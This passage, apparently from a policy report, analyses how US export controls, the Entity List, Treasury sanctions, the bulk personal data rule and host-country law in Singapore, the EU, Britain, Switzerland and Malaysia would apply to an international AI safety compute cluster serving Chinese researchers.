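As long as the new weights stay in Zurich and use no unpublished American technology, they are probably outside the EAR. If the Boston team copies them to its own server, they become subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99, unless the team intends to publish them as fundamental research. The team may not want to publish a model it has made dangerous on purpose. Keeping such a model in Zurich and deleting it once the team has recorded its measurements avoids most of the legal difficulty and some of the danger.

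Work on this scale would also have stayed far below the limit in 4E091. The same 757 H100s would take about two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations that the entry allowed.

The model's own licence can be a greater obstacle. Some developers use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, which allow almost any modification. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures, which this experiment tries to do. The team should pick a model with a permissive licence or get the developer's written consent.

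The partners also need to agree on who may keep a copy of the resulting weights and whether one side may publish them without the other's consent. Once either side publishes them, the other cannot regain control of them.

### A trained model leaves with its users

Suppose a university in Beijing trains a small model from scratch on 200 of the cluster's H100s and downloads it. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, the operator does not become the exporter of results that a customer takes home. A Chinese team made the weights in Switzerland, so the EAR should not cover them merely because the chips are American. The operator still has to check Swiss law and who the user is.

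The AI Diffusion Rule would have required the operator to ask more questions about a large enough model. BIS's warning signs included a cloud provider helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer headquartered outside the allied countries. If the customer then exported the weights without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation. The warning has no practical effect without 4E091, but it suggests what officials would ask of an operator if they revived the control.

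BIS can still use chip licences to restrict where weights go. Its January 2026 conditions for chip sales to China limited who could receive weights trained on those chips, and it could impose a similar condition on a cluster that needs a licence for remote access. A cluster below the limit, in a country where its chips need no licence, would not be subject to such a condition.

A model is harder to release if it contains someone else's work. If a Chinese team fine-tunes a closed American model, the resulting file still holds most of what the American laboratory built. The file is probably still subject to the EAR, and the laboratory's contract will almost certainly forbid the team to take it. The team can often save its changes as an adapter, a much smaller file that is useless without the original model. The laboratory may agree to let the team take the adapter without the original weights.

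A model distilled from the American model's answers contains none of the original weights, so export law would probably give the laboratory little help once the distilled model had left the cluster. The operator could hold every large outbound file until someone has checked which model, data and jobs produced it. Small models and adapters may be under a gigabyte, so a size limit alone would miss some of them. The operator would therefore also need a record of every training job.

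## Listed users, sensitive data and penalties

Two laboratories in Beijing can request the same 50 chips for the same experiment and still need different treatment if one is on a US government list. The data a team brings can matter too. An operator that gets these checks wrong risks a fine, and BIS can cut off its supply of chips without taking it to court.

### What the Entity List restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs fairly little evidence to put a foreign organisation on the Entity List. It must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote. The committee must be unanimous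 to remove or change an entry (Federal Register, 2025).

Many Chinese entries on the Entity List require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, even EAR99 software, and BIS usually presumes denial. The 2025 notice added the National Time Service Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on these terms. BIS cited the center's support for China's military space activities and quantum technology.

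A listed laboratory can still download published papers, openly released models and public code, like anyone else.

### Whether a listed laboratory can use the cluster

On the better reading of the rules, a cloud provider can give a listed laboratory remote access to compute, within narrow limits. The Entity List controls items, so if remote access is a service, a listed laboratory that logs in, runs its own code and downloads its own results receives nothing subject to the EAR. BIS does not appear to have confirmed this reading for AI chips, and the computing power still counts towards the remote access limit.

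Small items supplied with the service are harder to manage. If the operator posts an American-made security key to the laboratory so that its staff can log in, it has sent a listed organisation an item subject to the EAR. Supplying a confidential manual from a chip manufacturer, the closed weights of an American model or a program that needs a licence key raises the same problem. An item can create this problem even if it is neither powerful nor expensive.

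American partners also face this problem. An unpublished test script written in Boston is probably EAR99, so its author can email it to an unlisted university in Beijing without a licence. Emailing it to a listed university requires a licence, unless the script is part of fundamental research that the team intends to publish. Collaborators on a shared cluster exchange such files every day.

The service argument is also weaker if the laboratory gets its own machines. If the operator gives a listed laboratory 20 servers for a year with full administrator rights, BIS could argue that the servers have a new end user, which would make the arrangement an in-country transfer. Ordinary accounts on a shared queue look much more like a service. An operator that wants to admit a listed laboratory would do well to publish its user guide, send login codes by phone instead of mailing hardware keys, and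 ask BIS for an advisory opinion first.

### Chinese AI laboratories and universities on the list

Some of the organisations that a safety cluster would most want as users are on the Entity List. BIS added Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, in January 2025 because it believed that Zhipu's AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Eight months earlier, Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

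The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, joined the list in March 2025. A year earlier, it had helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists discussed red lines for AI development. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *exports restricted to 82 more entities* describes the large round of additions that included the academy. Shipments already on their way had about a month to arrive, so a listing can interrupt a joint project almost immediately.

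The list includes SenseTime and iFlytek as well as Huawei. It also includes several universities with strong computer science departments, such as Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the University of Science and Technology of China. Beihang researchers, for example, publish on attacks that make AI models misbehave and on defences against them.

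Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab do not appear to be on the list. But BIS can add a user overnight, so the operator should recheck every user regularly, not only when it opens the account. It also needs to search for the aliases and addresses in each entry. A department of a listed university is part of that university, whatever name it uses on its application.

### Companies that listed organisations own

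Whether a listing covers a subsidiary currently depends on a trade truce. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listed organisation's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. The rule follows the Treasury's long-standing practice for sanctions (Federal Register, 2025). BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, after Washington and Beijing agreed to ease trade measures.

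That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. China continued its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked to the latest round of trade talks. The Affiliates Rule will automatically come back into force in January unless the Bureau acts again.

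For now, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed entity is not itself listed, but BIS treats the connection as a warning sign that items may reach the parent.

Suppose Zhipu owned 30 per cent of a Singapore start-up that was not itself on the list, and another listed company owned 25 per cent. Since the start-up has no majority owner, it may not count as a restricted-headquarters user. But the Affiliates Rule adds the two stakes together, and because they total 55 per cent, the operator would need a licence to send the start-up any unpublished American file.

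The rule would also make the checks harder. An exporter that knew of a listed shareholder but could not establish the size of its stake would have to resolve the question or get a licence. Before the suspension ends, an operator could start asking every company that applies for an account to list its shareholders.

### Treasury sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury, restricts dealings with people and organisations as well as the movement of items. US persons may not provide services to, accept money from or pay any person or organisation on its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Renting a single chip to a listed user would be a prohibited service, even if remote access is not an export.

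Most Chinese AI laboratories are not on the Treasury's list of blocked organisations. Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are on the Entity List but do not appear to be on the blocked list. SenseTime is on a different Treasury list, which stops Americans from buying its securities but not from providing services to it. A cloud operator is more likely to encounter a blocked organisation in cybersecurity. In January 2025 OFAC blocked Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that it accused of supporting hackers who attacked American infrastructure. An American engineer could not legally help that company test a model's hacking skills, even if the test used very little computing power.

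OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked owners together hold 50 per cent or more of it. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule does not affect this older practice.

Some sanctions cover almost everyone in a country. US persons need permission to provide most services to Iran, North Korea and Cuba, though OFAC grants general permission for certain academic and publishing activities, which might cover part of a research project. The restrictions on Russia are narrower but still matter to a data centre. In 2024 the Treasury barred US persons from providing IT consultancy to people in Russia and from supporting certain business and design software there.

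A Swiss operator with no American staff is not a US person, but it can still break US law if it causes an American to breach sanctions. A dollar payment from a blocked user usually does this, because it passes through an American bank. OFAC can also sanction foreigners who give significant support to certain blocked organisations, even if no American is involved. Many operators would therefore refuse blocked users entirely, since a small team would find it difficult to keep American staff away from them.

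### Datasets about Americans

A joint team can also break US law by sharing data. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, which took effect on 8 April 2025, limits US persons in giving China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to such data. The limits also apply to organisations based in those countries or at least half owned from them, to those organisations' employees, and to people who live in those countries.

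The rule would normally not cover a Chinese doctoral student who lives in Zurich and works for a Swiss university, but it would cover a visiting scholar still employed by a Shanghai laboratory.

Data becomes "bulk" when it covers more than a certain number of Americans or their devices, added up over 12 months:

| Type of data | More than | Possible use in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people | Testing models that analyse DNA |
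| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people | Testing biological models |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Detecting faked faces or voices |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | Testing whether a model can track people |
| Health data | 10,000 people | Studying medical advice in chat logs |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | Testing models for help with fraud |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people | Studying misuse through account records |

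The rule still applies to data after names are removed or the files are encrypted. It covers certain data about US government staff and sites in any amount. Data that anyone can get from an open repository is exempt, including most benchmarks that safety researchers use.

Chat logs are the most likely problem. An American lab might offer records of real conversations so that a joint team can study how people misuse a model. If more than 10,000 of the Americans in those logs discuss their health, the records could count as bulk health data, even if the team is only studying fraud.

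The rule's limits on US persons depend on the type of deal. They may not sell or license bulk data to Chinese recipients, or enter most commercial arrangements that give those recipients bulk human genomic data. Employment, supplier and investment agreements that give access to other bulk data are lawful if the American party follows federal security requirements, which are strict enough to keep the Chinese side from seeing usable records.

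When the department issued the rule, it explained that research collaborations are outside these limits if nobody exchanges money or anything else of value for the data. However, free computing time might count as something of value. If an American university supplies the chat logs and its Chinese partner pays for the chips, the arrangement starts to look like an exchange. Work under a US federal grant is exempt, though few joint projects with Chinese laboratories are likely to have one.

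Using a neutral operator does not remove the problem. If an American company licenses bulk data to a Swiss foundation, the contract must bar the foundation from passing it on to Chinese users, and the company must report any known breach to the department. Models can also leak data, and the department's examples include a chatbot that can reveal personal records from its training data. A team that fine-tunes a model on real conversations should therefore test what it has memorised before Chinese partners query it. For many experiments, synthetic conversations would avoid these problems at little cost.

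### Penalties and who bears them

Under export control law, BIS can penalise anyone who causes, aids or solicits a violation, not just the company that ships a chip. General Prohibition Ten covers financing an item as well as buying or using it. An American foundation therefore risks penalties if it pays for servers that it knows the supplier shipped without a required licence. So does the manager who approves the payment, or an administrator who knowingly sends controlled software to a listed laboratory, even if they were following instructions.

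BIS can usually impose civil penalties without proving that anyone meant to break the law. If an administrator emails a confidential manual to a researcher without realising that the researcher works for a listed university, that can still be a violation. BIS may close a minor case like this with a warning letter. The remote access rule is different because its licence requirement depends on knowledge.

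The maximum civil penalty under the EAR, as adjusted for inflation in January 2025, was $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. For one unlicensed delivery of ten servers worth $300,000 each, the maximum would be $6 million. Violations of sanctions or the rule on personal data carry a similar maximum, $377,700 or twice the transaction's value. Free software has almost no transaction value, so the fixed amount applies, but sending it to 20 people could count as 20 violations.

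Criminal penalties under all three sets of rules go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. Prosecutors must prove wilfulness, which generally means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Someone who hid a user's name from a supplier might well meet that test, but someone who mistakenly believed the user was not listed would not.

A foreign employee whom American prosecutors cannot reach at home still risks arrest when travelling. The EAR require an operator to keep its records for only five years, but it should probably keep them for ten, because the government has that long to bring cases over sanctions or personal data.

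### Cutting off an operator without a trial

Losing access to American hardware would usually hurt a foreign cluster more than a fine. BIS can issue a temporary denial order when it believes a violation is imminent. The order can bar a company from any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and bar others from supplying it with them. BIS can issue the order without hearing the company first, for up to 180 days, and can renew it. In 2018 a longer denial order forced ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, to halt its main operations within weeks. ZTE paid $1 billion to have it lifted.

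BIS can also put the operator on the Entity List without giving notice or holding a hearing. The 2018 Act rules out ordinary court review, so the operator can bring mainly constitutional claims and claims that BIS exceeded its powers. A listed operator can ask for removal, and BIS estimates that the request takes 15 hours to prepare. The committee must agree unanimously to grant it.

After a listing, replacement parts and licensed software would need export licences that BIS would probably refuse, and American researchers would need a licence to upload unpublished code. Joint work on the cluster could therefore end well before the hardware wore out.

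BIS used this power in November 2026, when it listed the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The listing covers all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, describes the listing as a bar on American-made semiconductors, which is close to its practical effect.

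The reason BIS gave was a "significant risk" that the companies would take part in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, but it did not say that any diversion had happened. Reuters reported that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to defend itself.

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a timeline of the Megaspeed case. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but neither department has announced charges.

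Megaspeed says it complied with the law. It said it had cooperated with inspections and hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law. Singapore's prime minister said the authorities had questioned the former chief executive and released her because there was no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

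Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it. A safety cluster under investigation could likewise lose its supplier long before any official reached a conclusion. This is a reason to show BIS the plan before buying anything, and to choose a supplier that already knows who the users will be.

### Cases that have reached the courts

The clearest case involving a Chinese university is that of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in combined penalties. It admitted supplying hardware, software and technology between 2015 and 2021 to the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 over its supercomputers. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary dealt with the university under an alias for it, Central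 South CAD Center.

An operator could face the same trick on a small scale if a "centre" that shares an address with a listed university applied for an account. But the amounts would be very different, and Cadence's case involved a valuable product and staff who knew who the customer was.

The claims in Singapore's prosecution over Nvidia servers are still only allegations. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged four companies and three people in July 2026. Three executives of one business group allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that their own companies would be the end users of servers. The servers went on to Malaysia, and the authorities said they most likely contained items subject to US export controls.

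Police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. The group's chief executive, who faces 11 charges, allegedly bought it with more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, the director of another firm, with 41 offences. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) links the charges to 917 servers and gives the offence as consenting to fraud, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) gives it as consenting to money laundering. No verdict has been reported.

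The prosecutors charged these people with lying to their suppliers, not with breaking American export law. The operator of a safety cluster has to fill in the same kind of end-user statement when it buys servers. If it writes that it will use the machines itself and leaves out the Chinese laboratories that will log in, it could face a fraud case in its own country even if the remote access needed no US licence.

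The Justice Department counts 17 people charged, though not necessarily convicted, in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. There is no known enforcement case against a research cluster, or against a supplier for serving one. This may be because hardly any such clusters exist, so it is weak evidence that officials would be lenient.

### How suppliers have reacted

Suppliers can pull back before anyone is prosecuted. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December 2026 article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. The article adds that Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

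AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, gives a larger figure for the effect of the November rule. It attributes to the firm SemiAnalysis an estimate that customers and providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out. The figure needs some caution because the summary wrongly describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, and because a delayed contract may still go ahead once a licence arrives.

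Nanos and colleagues estimate at least $11 billion for 2026, based on public trade statistics on server shipments. This estimate does not confirm the larger figure, because it measures hardware rather than cancelled cloud contracts.

If a university in Singapore orders servers this winter, its supplier may refuse the order before BIS has seen an application. The university can reduce that risk by sending its list of users, its cap on their computing power and its ownership records with the order.

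## The law of the host country

An operator that meets every US requirement must still comply with the export controls of the country where its servers are. US law applies to American chips anywhere in the world, whereas Singapore, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland mostly control what leaves their own territory. A researcher in Beijing can use a server in Zurich without the server leaving Switzerland, so none of the four has a general control on renting out computing power. They do control transfers of some electronic files, some kinds of assistance, and exports that could contribute to weapons.

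| Host | Does it control renting out computing power? | Does it control helping a foreign user? | What triggers the catch-all? | Who gives permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Not in general | Only if the help conveys listed technology or breaches UN sanctions | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and missiles to deliver them | Singapore Customs |
| European Union | Not in general, but sanctions ban some services to Russia | Yes, if it concerns listed items meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | The same weapons, and certain military uses in embargoed countries | The member state's authority, such as BAFA in Germany |
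| United Kingdom | Not in general | Yes, if it supports weapons of mass destruction | The same weapons, and military uses in listed countries, including China | Export Control Joint Unit |
| Switzerland | Not in general | Only in special cases, such as services to foreign armed forces | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and missiles to deliver them | SECO, the economic affairs secretariat |

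A catch-all clause requires permission to export some items that are not on any control list, because of how someone may use them. This matters to a safety cluster because none of these host countries appears to list the weights of general-purpose AI models. If a team trains a model in Singapore or Munich and downloads the weights in Shanghai, the weights are usually an unlisted item, so only a catch-all clause or sanctions could stop the transfer.

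All four host countries draw their export control lists largely from the same international agreements, which control computers by their speed on 64-bit calculations. A server with eight H100s probably exceeds the limit. This does not affect remote users, but the operator may need a permit to send a failed server abroad for repair or to move machines to a second site.

### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires a permit to transfer listed goods or technology. According to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions SGCO2025*, a transfer can mean moving goods out of or through the country, exporting a document that contains controlled technology, or transmitting that technology by computer. A laboratory in Shanghai that runs its own code on a Singapore cluster and downloads the measurements does none of these things, unless the results contain listed technology. The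 cluster's operator needs a permit to email the laboratory controlled information about making a chip, and should assume it also needs one to put that information on a server the laboratory can open.

Singapore's catch-all applies if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that someone will use an item for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, or if the authorities have told the exporter so. It does not cover conventional weapons. If a Chinese university trained a model on the cluster to classify radar signals for naval ships, the catch-all would probably not stop the university from downloading the model, although the project could still lead BIS to put the operator on the Entity List.

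The Act does not appear to require a separate permit for technical assistance. An engineer in Singapore can therefore help a Chinese user with a training run as long as the advice conveys no listed technology. Other regulations, which carry out UN sanctions, restrict the help that can be given to countries such as North Korea.

Singapore does not enforce the US chip controls as such. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), a minister called them unilateral and said the country had no legal obligation to enforce them. The foreign minister said the same day that 200 countries could each issue their own measures, and Singapore need not enforce them all (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The position had not changed by April 2026, when the Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export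 controls* (2026) that the government would investigate only breaches of Singapore's own laws.

An operator in Singapore that gave Chinese users more than 12,000,000 TPP without a US licence might therefore break no Singaporean law, but that would not mean the government approved. The government expects companies to take other countries' controls into account, and Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore warns companies* (2025) quotes an official notice that it does not condone businesses using their association with Singapore to get around them. Singapore Customs also helps American investigators as far as local law permits. A false statement to a chip supplier can be fraud under Singaporean law, as the prosecutions over Nvidia servers show.

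### The European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* applies directly in every member state, but national authorities decide on applications for export authorisation. Its definition of export includes sending software or technology electronically outside the EU and making it available electronically to people there. If an operator in Munich puts controlled chip-design software in a shared folder that a Beijing team can open, it may need authorisation even if nobody in Beijing opens the folder. BAFA, the German export control office, has warned universities that access from abroad to controlled technology on a server can be an export. BIS's rules on releasing technology are narrower on this point.

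None of this covers renting out a machine on which users run their own code. The European Commission does not appear to have published guidance on renting out computing power as such. Its non-binding recommendation *Internal compliance programmes for controls of research involving dual-use items* (2021) covers how research organisations should organise their checks, and a university could use it as a starting point.

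Sanctions are the exception. In October 2025 the EU banned the supply of high-performance computing and certain AI services to the Russian government and to organisations established in Russia. The operator of a cluster in the EU could therefore give a Chinese university access under European law and still have to refuse one in Moscow, however few chips it asked for.

Article 4 of the regulation contains the catch-all. It applies to unlisted items that are or may be intended for:

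- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, such as building an item into military equipment
- parts for military equipment that someone exported without permission

The exporter needs authorisation if its national authority has told it of such a use. If the exporter learns of such a use on its own, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

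It is doubtful whether the military part of Article 4 covers China. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision or resolution of the Council of the EU, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. National authorities may read the definition differently, so an operator should ask its own.

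Article 8 controls technical assistance. The definition, which EU Monitor reproduces, covers "any technical support related to repairs", as well as development, testing, advice and training, including over the telephone. Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* explains that the same uses trigger this control as in Article 4, and that a provider who becomes aware of such a use must notify the national authority. The article covers assistance with listed items, though member states can extend it to unlisted ones. It exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

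Suppose an engineer in Munich helps a university in Beijing fix a crashed job on a group of H100 servers. The servers are probably listed items, so Article 8 could apply. The engineer needs no authorisation unless the help concerns one of the prohibited uses, and an experiment on whether a model hides its reasoning is not one of them. Article 8 depends on where the provider lives or works from, so it covers Swiss or Indian engineers who live in Munich as well as Germans.

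### The United Kingdom and Switzerland

The EU regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland, as the UK government's *NTE 2021/12* (2021) explains, while Great Britain uses its own version of the earlier EU regulation. A cluster in Belfast would therefore be subject to partly different rules from one in Edinburgh. The Export Control Order 2008 adds controls on electronic transfers and technical assistance. When a file passes through a cloud service, the British authorities mainly consider where the sender and intended recipient are, and give much less weight to the server's location.

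British law is stricter on China than Singaporean law. Since 2022 Britain's military end-use control has covered China. Under it, the government can require a licence to export unlisted items, including software, that are meant for the Chinese armed forces or police, by notifying the exporter. The university that trained the naval radar model could download it freely from a cluster in Singapore, but if the cluster were in Edinburgh, the government might write to its operator forbidding the transfer without a licence.

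The British control on technical assistance covers fewer purposes than Article 8, because the help must be connected with weapons of mass destruction, but more items, because the item need not be listed. A British engineer who knew that a training run supported a missile programme connected with such weapons would need a licence even if the user supplied all the software.

In Switzerland, the Goods Control Act and its ordinance cover goods, software and technology. Exporters need SECO's permission to export listed items, including by electronic transfer. The catch-all covers unlisted items if the exporter knows, or SECO has told it, that they are for use in weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. Switzerland decides case by case whether to adopt EU sanctions, and has adopted most of those on Russia.

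The Goods Control Act does not control technical assistance in general, but Switzerland's law on private security services provided abroad may apply. It requires anyone who, from Switzerland, supports, advises or trains foreign armed forces to declare the work to the Foreign Ministry beforehand, and the ministry can forbid it. The law should not cover an ordinary evaluation project with a civilian university, but it probably would cover teaching a military academy's staff to fine-tune models.

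### Malaysia's permit for American chips

Malaysia went further than these hosts on one point when its trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moves them through the country, needs a permit. Exporters must give at least 30 days' notice. The ministry relied on the catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 because the chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled items.

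Malaysia's permit requirement applies to moving chips, so an operator would need a permit to ship spare servers to a partner site, but a Chinese laboratory could log in to a cluster in Johor without one. The requirement also gives the government little information about chips as they arrive. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the trade minister told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new US rules because they did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked Washington for a list of importers.

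### When host law limits what the operator can tell Washington

A US licence may require the operator to name its remote users, open its logs or admit inspectors. Some of these steps can raise problems under the host country's law, and the operator should settle those problems before it accepts the conditions.

A register of researchers, with their employers and projects, is personal data. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of such data outside the EU, and a foreign authority's demand does not by itself make a transfer lawful. Swiss and Singaporean law also restrict transfers abroad, on different terms. The simplest precautions are to tell applicants before they get an account that US officials may see their details, which may lead some Chinese users not to apply, and to give officials no more than the licence requires.

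The Swiss Criminal Code adds two obstacles. Article 271 forbids anyone to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, so a BIS officer would need Swiss consent to count the chips in Zurich. Article 273 forbids giving business secrets to foreign authorities, so an operator that handed BIS the logs of a Swiss start-up sharing the cluster could commit an offence unless the start-up had agreed. Contracts can deal with most of this, and the government can authorise an inspection.

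The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 bars EU companies from complying with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It does not list the US chip controls, so an operator in Munich may refuse a Chinese laboratory because of the 12,000,000 TPP limit. The same operator could break EU law by turning away a Cuban university because of the US embargo, but any American staff it has might break US law by serving that university.

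### The pressure on host governments

BIS has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November 2026 rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements and "downgrading the country’s status in the U.S. export control regime".

A downgrade could affect industries that have nothing to do with AI. Exporters can send many controlled goods to the EAR's most trusted group of countries without applying for individual licences. Switzerland is in that group, and Singapore is in a second one with narrower privileges. If Switzerland lost its place, Swiss makers of sensors or aircraft parts might have to wait longer for American components because of how their government had treated a data centre. A finance or trade minister might well think a research cluster is too small to justify that risk.

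BIS does not appear to have defined "tolerate". This matters for Singapore, which openly declines to enforce US export controls and so could look tolerant to an American official. Yet Singapore has prosecuted people for lying to server suppliers and joined US officers in inspecting Megaspeed. It seems to be trying to show that it punishes deception without enforcing US controls on Washington's behalf.

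A host has good reason not to simply copy the US rules into its own law, since doing so would make it less attractive to Chinese researchers and might expose it to Chinese countermeasures. Singapore's trade ministry has stressed that its approach is the same for all trading partners. Swiss neutrality law does not oblige Switzerland to treat American and Chinese customers alike in peacetime, because it concerns wars between states.

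Singapore first responded to the November rule by seeking an arrangement with Washington. In a joint statement reported in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said they were talking to affected companies and to US authorities about "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, repeated this the same day, as Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. The same article reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry had complained that American investigators did little to help with its own cases, despite repeated requests.

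Malaysia's government told its data centre industry to follow the November rule. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would ask Washington to clarify the licensing terms and how the rule treats services to third parties, and would then inform all 117 approved data centre projects. The treatment of third-party services matters most to a safety cluster, which exists to provide them.

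On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept US conditions on what American companies make in Malaysia, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and producing chips for their own markets. He said he had told President Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila. His examples concerned factories, so it is unclear how Malaysia would respond if Washington objected to Chinese researchers using a Malaysian data centre.

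Other governments were more reserved. Thailand's finance ministry expected chips to arrive somewhat later, saw no reason to panic and thought the rule could help bring order to the country's data centre industry, the news site Posttoday (2026) reported. Brazil's government was still assessing the rule's effect, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

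These replies mainly concern companies and investment. A university or foundation that wanted a safety cluster in one of these countries would have to persuade the government to raise its case as well. Singapore, the usual venue for meetings on joint safety research, is probably the most promising host. In October 2026 it signed an agreement with Anthropic on technical exchanges with its AI safety institutions. It could present a cluster with a published user list and a fixed cap on computing power as a small test of trusted access.

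Government backing would help in any host country, because BIS would have an official counterpart who knew who was using the machines. That backing would not bind the United States, however, and a government that had vouched for a cluster might demand stricter checks than BIS does, because it would have more to lose if a user turned out to work for the Chinese military.

### International-organisation status

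A host could also give the cluster a legal status like that of CERN. States usually create an international organisation by treaty, and the host signs a headquarters agreement setting out its privileges. Switzerland's Host State Act of 2007 lets the government grant privileges and immunities to such bodies, and Singapore and the United Kingdom have their own statutes for this. A private foundation would seldom qualify, so its founders would normally need several governments to join.

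The organisation could have substantial protection inside the host country. Police could not enter its site without its consent, and courts could not hear most claims against it or order the seizure of its servers. Its archives, including the logs of users' experiments, would normally be inviolable too. A Chinese laboratory might value this protection against a Swiss court ordering the operator to disclose its work.

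The host could exempt the organisation from some of its own export controls. The 1946 convention on the privileges of the United Nations frees the UN from restrictions on imports and exports of articles for its official use. A headquarters agreement could copy that clause, though under most such agreements the organisation is also expected to respect local law and prevent abuse of its privileges.

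Immunity would let the organisation ignore a fine, but it would not secure the supply of chips or replacement parts, which the organisation could not make itself. Nvidia and Taiwanese server manufacturers would not share the immunity, so they would still need any US licence that a delivery required, and BIS could refuse to grant one.

American staff would also remain US persons. The Entity List would still limit what American researchers could send to a listed Chinese partner, even if both worked on the same immune cluster.

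An earlier dispute shows that an organisation with legal immunity can still face practical constraints. In 2012 American lawmakers objected when they learned that the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency in Geneva, had supplied American-made computers to North Korea and Iran. An American bank had reportedly refused to process one of the payments. Independent reviewers concluded that US law did not bind the agency, but they sharply criticised its decision, and the agency tightened its procedures.

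SESAME, a particle accelerator in Jordan, is a closer parallel because its members include rivals such as Iran, Israel and the Palestinian Authority. The organisation was founded in 2004 and opened the accelerator in 2017, which suggests how long a treaty body can take. Its rival members have stayed, but financial sanctions prevented Iran from paying its contributions for years. A safety cluster that relied on Chinese funding could have the same trouble if the United States sanctioned the paying institution.

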